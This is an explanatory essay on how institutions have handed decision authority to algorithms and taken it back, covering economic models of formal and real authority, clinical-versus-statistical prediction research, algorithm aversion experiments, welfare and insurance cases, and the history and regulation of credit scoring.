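# How societies have granted decision authority to algorithms and taken it back

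## What it means to give an algorithm authority and to take it back

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a formula or computer program to decide, or help decide, a case, such as whether a bank lends, whether a prisoner is released or whether an aircraft climbs. An algorithm here is any set procedure that turns facts about a case into a result, and it need not run on a computer. A clerk who adds up points on a printed form and must refuse everyone below 200 is applying one. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, uses a similar definition that includes rules written by people as well as machine-learning models.

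Older cases are useful because institutions that adopted paper scoring tables faced the same choices as institutions that adopt software. They had to decide how far staff could depart from the total, who would answer for a wrong result, and what would make them give the table up. The older cases are a poorer guide to speed and volume, since staff using a printed form cannot score ten thousand files overnight. They are also a poorer guide to how visible the rules are, since anyone can read on the form how many points each answer earns.

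Most of the evidence comes from consumer credit; parole, bail and sentencing; welfare debt collection in Australia and Michigan; fraud detection in European welfare offices; automation in cockpits and cars; and share trading. The newest case is AI agents, which take a sequence of actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step instruction.

Decision authority is the power to settle what is done in a case, unless someone with a right to intervene does so. Much computer use involves no such power. A spreadsheet that totals a borrower's debts, for example, saves the loan officer some arithmetic, but the officer still decides whether to lend. A simple test is whether a decision would take effect without further human action. Loan software has formal power over an application if it would send a refusal letter with no staff present, rather than leave the file until someone returned.

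An algorithm can therefore do the work while a person makes the final decision, and many people seem to want this arrangement. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over, from booking travel to responding to emotional distress. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting the agent carry out much of a task while a person kept some oversight or the final decision. These were stated preferences about imagined scenarios, so they don't show whether people who keep the final decision go on to exercise it. Economists had a theory about that well before AI agents existed.

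### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, and the board in turn approves what the executives propose. This happens because a superior, who can always reverse a subordinate, will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and wants roughly the same things.

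Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who proposes a project. Each of them may or may not find out what the available projects are worth. The principal finds out with probability E and then picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she does not find out, the agent may have done so, with probability e, and he proposes his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

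EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her own investigation.

The second term covers the cases where she rubber-stamps the agent's proposal. She does so because αB is better than nothing and a project picked blindly might do serious harm. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, she has full formal authority in every case, but she makes her own choice in 10% of them, accepts the agent's proposal in 81%, and does nothing in the remaining 9%.

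The model also shows why checking tends to fade. The principal's gain from a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − αe)B, so the better the proposals, the less she gains from examining any one of them. With α at 0.8 and e at 0.9, this expression equals 0.28B; with a nearly perfect agent, say α at 0.95 and e at 1, it drops to 0.05B. Principals also check less thoroughly when they have many subordinates to attend to or must decide quickly. The number of subordinates one manager can handle is her span of control, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same problem of how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or letting too many errors through.

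An algorithm has no career interests and exerts no effort, so it fits Aghion and Tirole's model of a human agent only loosely. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to include an AI that finds the best option with probability q at no effort, and a human who has to work to learn anything. If the AI holds the final say, the human's reward for effort is proportional to 1 − q. If the human holds it, the reward is proportional to 1 − βq, where β measures how well the AI's choice suits the human. With q and β both at 0.9, those figures are 0.10 and 0.19. People therefore work harder when they have the right to decide, but as β approaches 1 the difference disappears, and a person with full formal authority has little more reason to stay alert than one with none. In the paper's words, humans "fall asleep at the wheel".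 An organisation may therefore do better with a less reliable AI than it could have had, because its staff have more reason to pay attention. These results follow from assumptions about incentives, not from measurements of how often real reviewers stop paying attention.

ProPublica reported from internal documents that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months using a system that let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A doctor signed every denial, so formal authority remained with the doctors, as it was supposed to. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), plaintiffs argued in a lawsuit that the company had wrongfully delegated its duty to evaluate claims to the system, and that the doctors could only have been confirming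 the algorithm's results in bulk. Axios also reported that about 80% of the denials that customers appealed were overturned. That figure is not the error rate for all 300,000, because people appeal when they think they have a case. The average review time is stronger evidence that the doctors were not evaluating the claims themselves, since nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Real authority is usually harder to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates who expect a refusal will not make the proposal. An algorithm is overridden when a person replaces its result in a particular case. Counting overrides has a similar flaw, because a low rate might mean that reviewers are not checking the results, that they check and agree, or that the designers adjusted the formula until reviewers stopped objecting. Distinguishing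 these explanations requires other evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each case or whether they catch errors inserted deliberately.

Rules can also make overriding an algorithm so difficult that few people try. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, officially to support staff. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the profile determined what assistance a person could apply for, and the rules made it difficult to move anyone to a different one. A score can therefore be binding in practice even if it is called advice. European law has had to develop its own test for when a score counts as a decision.

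Some of the control over a decision may lie outside the institution whose managers are responsible for it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still approve the decision, and that the vendor has already limited what the system will recommend. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama language model from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The tuned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a business scenario justified a change. These scenario tests were run on the models alone, so they cannot show how far real managers defer to such recommendations.

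### A scale of authority

Engineers began grading the division of labour between people and machines two decades before the economists wrote. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, where an operator on the surface cannot steer every movement of a mechanical arm. They set out ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a designer can choose a different level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system may therefore gather and analyse information entirely by itself while a person makes the decision.

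Five steps cover most of what institutions do when they give an algorithm authority or take it back. For example, a woman asks her bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's formula gives her 580 points, but she needs 600 to pass.

| The system | What happens to her application | Who can change the result, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | The loan officer sees the 580 and the debts behind it, then decides. | The officer makes the decision in the first place. It costs her the time to read the file. |
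| Recommends | The screen shows "refuse", and nothing happens until the officer confirms. | The officer, by choosing to approve. The bank may want a written reason. |
| Acts unless vetoed | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. | The officer, if she opens the file before five. After that she has to undo a refusal. |
| Acts and reports | The refusal goes out at once and appears on the officer's list the next morning. | The officer or her manager, who must reopen the file and write again to someone who may have borrowed elsewhere. |
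| Acts alone | The refusal goes out and nobody at the bank receives notice of it. | Whoever runs the system, usually after the applicant complains. She bears most of the cost. |

Every row has the same score, 580, and the same pass mark. The rows differ in how much effort it takes to get a different answer and who has to make it. In the top two rows the output is advisory, so a human may follow or ignore it. From the third row down it is binding, which means it takes effect unless a stated exception applies. On paper, the most important break is between "recommends" and "acts unless vetoed", because if the officer does nothing, the application is delayed under the first and refused under the second. In practice, an officer with 400 files a day may confirm every recommendation without reading it, and her bank then operates like one lower in the table even though its written policy hasn't changed.

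The lower rows resemble what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse him afterwards at a cost c. She does so only when the mistake costs her more than c. Suppose reopening a file costs the bank $300 in staff time. If wrongly refusing this applicant loses the bank $200 in profit, the refusal stands, even if the officer knows it is wrong. If it loses the bank $2,000, she reverses it. The bank does not count the applicant's loss unless a law, a court or a newspaper makes it do so. Approvals have a different c from refusals, since a bank that has paid out $10,000 by mistake has to get it back from someone who may have spent it.

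A single scale does not account for the stakes, and a program that acts alone on $500 overdrafts has less power than one that acts alone on mortgages. It is also easy to misuse as a design manual. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan himself wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and that he thought the American road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles suited their purpose poorly. The scale works well enough for the more modest task of recording how much authority a system had before and after an institution changed its mind.

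### Four kinds of withdrawal

A withdrawal is any reduction of an algorithm's authority. It takes one of four forms, and the same bank could adopt any of them.

- **Abolition.** The bank switches the formula off for good, and its officers judge applications some other way.
- **Demotion to advice.** The score still appears on the screen, but a refusal now needs an officer's decision.
- **Restriction.** The formula keeps its binding force over fewer cases or under new conditions. It might decide loans below $5,000 only, or approve applicants but never refuse them.
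- **Suspension.** The bank stops using the formula for a time and leaves open whether it will return.

A formula keeps its authority when an officer overrides one result, because it has the same power over the next applicant. It also keeps its authority when the bank corrects a faulty weight and carries on as before. Johnson and colleagues make a similar distinction between repair and what they call abandonment, an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it does or might do. Abandonment is close to abolition, though it also covers systems that never went into service and so had no authority to lose. Of their 40 cases, 24 had ended in abandonment. That 60% is not an estimate of how often algorithms lose their authority, because the researchers looked only for systems that somebody had already tried to get rid of.

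Demotion needs the closest monitoring. It always reduces an algorithm's formal authority, but applicants will notice no difference if officers go on confirming every score. In nearly the reverse case, lawmakers attached duties to the use of credit scorecards, and lenders went on relying on them.

When an algorithm loses its authority, the trigger is easy to confuse with the underlying fault. The trigger is the event immediately before the withdrawal that people credit with causing it, such as a judgment, a crash or a front-page story. The underlying fault is whatever was wrong with the system or with how the institution used it. Johnson and colleagues describe an Arkansas algorithm, known as RUGS, that allocated hours of home care to people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. It cut the hours of many disabled people, and when one beneficiary asked for the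 system to be turned off, no one in the state could explain that person's cut. The fault was there from the start. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, and the trigger was a state court ruling that had invalidated it.

Some of the organisations in the 40 cases dropped an algorithm within hours of discovering the harm, while others let the harm continue for years. The trigger for dropping an algorithm can also differ from its original fault. Job-centre staff and unemployed people in Poland had trouble with the profiling system from the beginning, partly because they could not see how it worked. The government ended it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds, a defect that a government can fix without changing the formula. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspect that some organisations had reasons they did not announce,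 such as pressure from shareholders or a poor financial forecast.

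## Reasons for handing decisions to a formula

Knowing why an institution adopted a formula makes it easier to work out why it gave the formula up. The usual explanations for adoption are accuracy, cost per decision, speed, pressure from competitors, consistency and control over staff, and protection from blame. An institution may have several of these reasons, and the one it announces may not be the most important. Accuracy has by far the most research behind it.

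### Accuracy

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts about 20 comparisons of the two methods published by 1954. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

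Some of these rules were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page form and test results. An equation with two inputs, an aptitude score and the high-school record, predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

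*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same data, reported that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the experts. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Under other analyses, the formula clearly won in as few as 33% of the studies. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

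In these results, the evidence that formulas are rarely worse than experts is stronger than the evidence that they are usually better. A formula that only matches experts may still be worth adopting if it costs less to run. The studies also compared forecasts, which are only part of a decision. A parole board with a perfect estimate of the chance of reoffending would still have to decide how high a chance is too high.

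Grove and Meehl also used the evidence to argue against letting experts override a formula freely. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, and an expert disagrees with it in 20 cases. If the expert is right in 12 of those 20, she gains 12 correct answers, loses 8 and finishes with 74. Experts generally do no better than the formula, so they can't be right more often than wrong when they disagree with it. Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. Many disagreements come from experts weighing the ordinary facts badly, and these could hide a smaller number of good overrides based on something the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg that will keep a keen filmgoer at home. They knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

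### Cost, speed and competition

A formula is expensive to build but cheap to use, while a human reviewer costs about the same for every file. If a formula costs $200,000 to develop and $1 per case to run, and a human review costs $25, the formula becomes cheaper overall after about 8,300 cases. Cost should therefore favour formulas in large institutions with many similar cases, such as consumer lenders. Formulas can also save a great deal of time. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on the claims they denied, and would have needed 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each.

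Speed is a separate reason, because some decisions have to be made faster than any number of staff could make them. Share prices can change before a trader has finished reading them, so a firm that wants to trade on these changes has to let a program place the orders. The program only has to be good enough to be worth using, and the firm doesn't need to show that it has better judgement than a person.

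Competition can force a formula on managers who don't want one. For example, two car insurers might charge every driver $1,000 a year, when half of the drivers cost $600 in claims and the other half cost $1,400. If one insurer adopts a formula that tells them apart and offers the safe drivers $800, the other insurer's safe drivers will switch. Its remaining customers will pay $1,000 and cost $1,400, so it must raise its prices or find a formula of its own. A public agency has no rival to take its cases, but a shrinking budget may put similar pressure on it to adopt a formula.

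### Consistency and control over staff

A formula based only on an expert's own judgments can predict better than the expert. Grove and Meehl describe a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians read personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings to imitate how that clinician weighed the scores. All 29 equations predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a person, an equation applies the same weights to every case. Other researchers have replicated the result in 15 studies, though the improvement is small.

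Consistency also gives managers control. A bank with 200 loan officers has 200 slightly different lending policies, and its head office can't easily observe any of them. If every officer has to follow the same score, head office can change the policy for all of them in an afternoon.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to officials' discretion as the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines automated their decisions. At first, officials dealt with people directly and used their own judgement, an arrangement the paper calls a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but software guides them through the questions and limits the answers. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly every case from start to finish. A camera photographs a speeding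 car, a computer finds the owner from the number plate, and the fine goes out. The remaining staff answer queries and complaints and maintain the system.

In this account, discretion moves to the lawyers, managers and programmers who turn legislation into software. They have to define, for example, when a student counts as living away from home, and that definition then applies to every applicant. Bovens and Zouridis worried that legislatures and courts, which had learned to supervise officials, had little practice at supervising system designers. The shift also changes the pattern of mistakes, because a poorly written definition harms everyone it covers in the same way, rather than only the people in one careless caseworker's files.

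### Protection from blame

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. An official with secure standing can defend a decision as his considered opinion. If he has little standing and powerful critics, that defence won't satisfy anyone. But by following a published rule, he can reply that anyone else would have reached the same figure and that he played no personal part in the result.

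Porter's best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs. The Corps had considerable freedom in calculating these figures until railways, electricity companies and rival federal agencies began to attack them. It responded with increasingly detailed and uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. French state engineers were at least as mathematically skilled, but they belonged to a respected elite and kept more freedom to use their own judgement. Porter therefore sees strict rules as a sign of institutional weakness. Because his evidence comes from historical cases he chose, it shows how the mechanism works better than how common it is.

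The fear of blame can also push people away from a formula. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who make forecasts using their own information and an algorithm's signal. The less skilled workers would do best to follow the algorithm, but doing so shows their employer that they have little to add, so they sometimes override it to look more capable. Whether fear of blame pushes people toward a formula or away from it presumably depends on what their critics suspect. Officials accused of favouritism gain from following a rule, and a judge who fears blame for a release may gain too, while professionals who sell their expertise have more to lose.

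### Why adoption took so long

The spread of formulas since 1954 is hard to explain if accuracy was the main reason for adopting them. Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of consistent findings. Accuracy also doesn't explain which fields adopted formulas early. The eight studies that favoured experts came from no particular field or profession, so no field had an obvious reason to exempt its experts. Yet life insurers followed their statistical tables even when the company's own doctor disagreed, while most psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers had no comparable rule.

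Grove and Meehl mainly blamed poor scientific training. Many practitioners, they wrote, did not know that anyone had compared the two methods. They also suggested that experts feared for their jobs and self-respect. As an example, they imagined telling 20 social workers who write reports for judges that two of them could do the work. These explanations are plausible, but Grove and Meehl were committed advocates of formulas and did not base them on a survey of the people concerned.

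Incentives probably explain more of the difference between fields, since accurate formulas seem to be adopted mainly where somebody loses money by being wrong. An insurer that misjudges an applicant pays the claim and has a record of the loss, while a clinician who misjudges a patient may never find out and seldom loses money over it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues, which lists a lack of incentives among five causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms, along with false expectations and a lack of perceived control.

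### How people react when an algorithm makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested a further explanation, that people give up on algorithms after seeing them err. Its five studies had 2,367 participants in total. In the basic design, participants played an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. One group first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

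The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on a second task, which was to rank American states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one.

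Part of the trouble was that people expected too much of the model. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it, though not always by much. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

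Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their answer. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and changes the answer to 152 has moved 45% of the way.

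| Task | Participants | Movement towards "algorithm" advice | Movement towards "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast the chart positions of songs | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to base their pay on an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. Expertise also mattered, as a group of 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source and was less accurate than ordinary participants who had received the same algorithmic advice.

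The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the researchers point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or were indifferent, before they saw its record. People seem to begin with a fair amount of trust in an algorithm and lose it quickly.

The kind of task also matters. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, though the dating experiment is an exception. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting findings on a larger scale, with a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for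 personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a person.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments and found a slight average aversion to AI (effect size −0.21). For bell-shaped data, this means a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time. They argue that the aversion is changing rapidly and depends partly on how researchers design their studies. People judged by an algorithm may not object much either. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an American law review article, reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of scenarios, especially if it offered a practical advantage.

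These findings concern individuals, most of whom had a few dollars at stake. People favoured the algorithm more strongly over someone else's estimate than over their own, so if the same holds inside institutions, managers are likely to be more willing to adopt a formula than the staff whose judgement it replaces. Staff may also accept a formula more easily if they keep some say. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

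### What each reason predicts about withdrawal

If an institution delegated decisions to a formula for a particular reason, we would expect it to take authority back when that reason no longer applies. The different explanations for delegation therefore lead to different predictions about when institutions will do so.

| Reason for delegating | The formula should lose authority when | Evidence against this explanation |
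|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Someone shows that staff or another method would make fewer errors | The institution drops the formula without comparing error rates |
| Cost per decision | Appeals, repayments and legal fees exceed the savings on staff | The institution keeps a formula that has become more expensive than staff |
| Speed | Errors accumulate faster than anyone can stop them, which should lead to limits or a pause | People take the decisions back permanently and work at their own pace |
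| Competition | A regulator restricts every firm at once, or rivals stop too | One firm gives up a profitable formula alone |
| Consistency and control | Managers come to trust their staff's judgement, or staff gain the power to resist | Managers restore discretion while still distrusting their staff |
| Protection from blame | The formula itself becomes the scandal | Officials keep the formula after the public has begun to blame them for it |

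One event can fit several explanations. A court that orders an agency to repay thousands of people makes the formula both expensive and embarrassing, and may also expose its errors. The order of events can help separate the explanations. If an agency knew about the errors for years but acted within a week of the first headlines, a wish to avoid blame explains the timing better than a concern for accuracy.

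Algorithm aversion implies that people will turn against an algorithm soon after they see it fail, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, and will tolerate one whose mistakes stay hidden. Everyone can see a plane crash, but when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, neither the bank nor the applicant ever learns that she would have repaid it.

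## Credit scoring as authority that was regulated and kept

Lenders can at least estimate how many of the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Credit scoring made that estimate a routine part of lending. American lenders have used scores since the late 1950s. Congress and regulators have since imposed requirements on scoring but have never taken away its authority.

### How a scorecard works

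A scorecard is a table of points. Each row is a characteristic, a fact about applicants that has helped predict repayment in the past, and each answer earns a fixed number of points. A small invented card might look like this:

| Characteristic | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 50. One: 25. Two or more: 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Below 50%: 35. From 50% to 90%: 20. Above 90%: 5 |
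| Length of credit history | Over 7 years: 30. From 2 to 7 years: 20. Under 2 years: 10 |
| Time at current address | Over 5 years: 25. From 2 to 5 years: 18. Under 2 years: 10 |

Suppose an applicant has missed one payment, uses 40% of her limit, has borrowed for ten years and moved house three years ago. Her points total 25 + 35 + 30 + 18 = 108, so she gets the loan if the cutoff is 100. A loan officer who treated each factor as a separate requirement, including a clean payment record, would have turned her down. On a scorecard, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) gives as one reason the two methods reach different decisions.

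The points come from the lender's past accounts. An analyst compares what the lender knew about each borrower at the start with how the account stood later, often 18 to 24 months on. A statistical method called logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the accounts that went bad from the rest. It works with the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so that

ln(chance of repayment ÷ chance of default) = a + b × score.

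If 20 points double the odds, b is ln 2 ÷ 20, or about 0.035. A typical model has 8 to 15 characteristics, and a traditional rule of thumb is that the sample should include at least 1,500 bad accounts. Lenders choose what counts as "bad", so one may use a single missed payment and another three months without paying. Finally, the analyst tests the model on accounts that were not used to build it.

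The score ranks applicants, but the lender chooses the cutoff. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Of these, 30 of the 100 with fewer than 80 points would default, as would 34 of the 200 with 80 to 99, 27 of the 300 with 100 to 119, and 18 of the 400 with 120 or more. Each repaid loan earns the lender $400, and each default costs it $3,000.

| Cutoff | Loans made | Defaults | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Profit |
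|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 109 (10.9%) | 0 | $29,400 |
| 80 | 900 | 79 (8.8%) | 70 | $91,400 |
| 100 | 700 | 45 (6.4%) | 236 | $127,000 |
| 120 | 400 | 18 (4.5%) | 509 | $98,800 |

Raising the cutoff from 100 to 120 prevents 27 defaults but turns away 273 people who would have repaid, and the bank ends up $28,200 worse off. Its best policy is to lend to anyone whose chance of default is below 400 ÷ 3,400, or about 12%. Under that policy it refuses 300 people, 236 of whom would have repaid.

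### From fifty letters to a national score

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the consulting firm Fair, Isaac in California in 1956 with about $2,400. According to Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007), which drew on interviews with former staff, the firm wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain credit scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Marketplace's *A brief history of the credit score* dates the letters to 1958, the year the firm installed its first scorecards. By 1960 the firm had a system for all 800 of American Investment's offices. The clerks there had no calculators, so the designers chose a card that needed only addition.

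To build each scorecard, analysts photographed handwritten ledger cards page by page, and women working at home coded the contents for a few cents a file. A scorecard cost roughly $32,000 to develop and suited only the lender whose records went into it. That works out to $10 per application for a lender scoring 3,200 applications, but ten cents for one scoring 320,000.

The Federal Reserve attributes the spread of credit scoring mainly to its low cost per decision. Credit card lenders make huge numbers of small loans that each earn very little, so they depend on cheap decisions. In its report, the Federal Reserve doubts that lenders could have offered such credit at anything like its current rates without scoring. Multimillion-dollar business loans support this explanation, since a lender makes few of them and its officers still judged each one individually.

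But cost doesn't explain why 49 lenders ignored the letter. Scoring became standard among most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers only by the end of the 1970s, about two decades after the letter. Poon attributes its spread more to Fair, Isaac's persistence in selling the scorecards and fitting them to each lender's records and staff. The firm also argued that scorecards saved money, because some applicants could reach the cutoff before the lender had bought a credit report, which cost two or three dollars. One former analyst recalled that this saving sometimes paid for the whole scorecard.

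The firm later built scores from those reports. Credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment records from many lenders, began running Fair, Isaac's models on their own computers in the 1980s. The first general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989, and by 1991 all three national bureaus offered one. Fair, Isaac adjusted the scales so that a given number meant the same risk at each bureau. A small lender could now buy a score without having any data of its own, and a poor rating now followed borrowers from one lender to the next.

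Mortgage lenders were the last lenders to adopt credit scoring. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, adopted FICO scores in 1995. By 2007 Fair Isaac estimated that its scores played a part in more than 75% of new mortgages.

The same score can have different authority in different loans. For some products the lender sets a minimum score, which makes the score binding. More often the score determines the interest rate, or the lender considers it alongside income and the value of the house. Freddie Mac's automated system did not formally deny anyone, but it could trigger a request for more documents or an extra charge to the lender for a risky loan. In a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, Europe's highest court considered whether a score can amount to a decision even when a different company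 makes the loan.

### What the law required

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. The rules prohibit the use of race, sex and similar traits in any credit decision, whether a person or a formula makes it.

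Regulation B also defines when a scorecard is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The scorecard must be based on data about past applicants who did and did not prove creditworthy, serve a legitimate business purpose, and follow accepted statistical methods. The lender must also revalidate it from time to time. Every other method counts as judgmental. A qualifying scorecard may award points for age, provided that it never marks down applicants aged 62 or over for being old. Loan officers have much less freedom to consider age.

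The law therefore both restricted and endorsed scoring. A lender with a sound scorecard could show a regulator how it treated every applicant, while a lender relying on its officers' judgement could not. In 1999 the Justice Department settled a discrimination case against Deposit Guaranty, a bank that used scores but let its officers override them freely. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003) prints accounts of the case by lawyers for the American Bankers Association and for Fair, Isaac. Both accounts blamed the overrides rather than the scoring model. Both organizations had an interest in that explanation, but other banks could still see that letting officers override scores freely was a legal risk. The bank that took over Deposit Guaranty limited its officers' power to override scores and reviewed any overrides they made.

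Lenders must also explain refusals. Under the Act and Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision, and a rejected applicant has a right to the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary suggests that lenders can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for people who only just passed.

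Suppose another applicant has never missed a payment but uses 95% of her limit, has borrowed for one year and has lived at her address for three. She gets 50 + 5 + 10 + 18 = 83 points and fails.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average near the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50 | 38 | +12 |
| Share of limit in use | 5 | 24 | −19 |
| Length of history | 10 | 22 | −12 |
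| Time at address | 18 | 17 | +1 |

The letter would list high balances and a short credit history as the reasons. If she paid her balances down below half of the limit, she would score 113 points and pass. The explanation is useful to her, but she can't learn from it whether the bank should penalise a short history at all.

### What the Federal Reserve found in 2007

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether credit scoring harmed minorities and other protected groups. Little research existed, because credit records don't include race or sex and federal law generally prevents lenders from collecting that information except for mortgages. To fill the gap, Federal Reserve staff matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. They compared the records from June 2003 with those from December 2004, using two commercial scores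 and one they had built.

In every group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind. According to Fair Isaac figures in the same report, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with less than 1% among those who scored 760 or more.

Black and Hispanic people had substantially lower average scores than white and Asian people, as did people under 30 compared with older people. Black borrowers fell behind more often than their scores predicted, and Asian borrowers and recent immigrants less often. The staff had no data on wealth, employment or education, so they could not fully explain these gaps. Black borrowers also seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, which may account for some of the difference in defaults.

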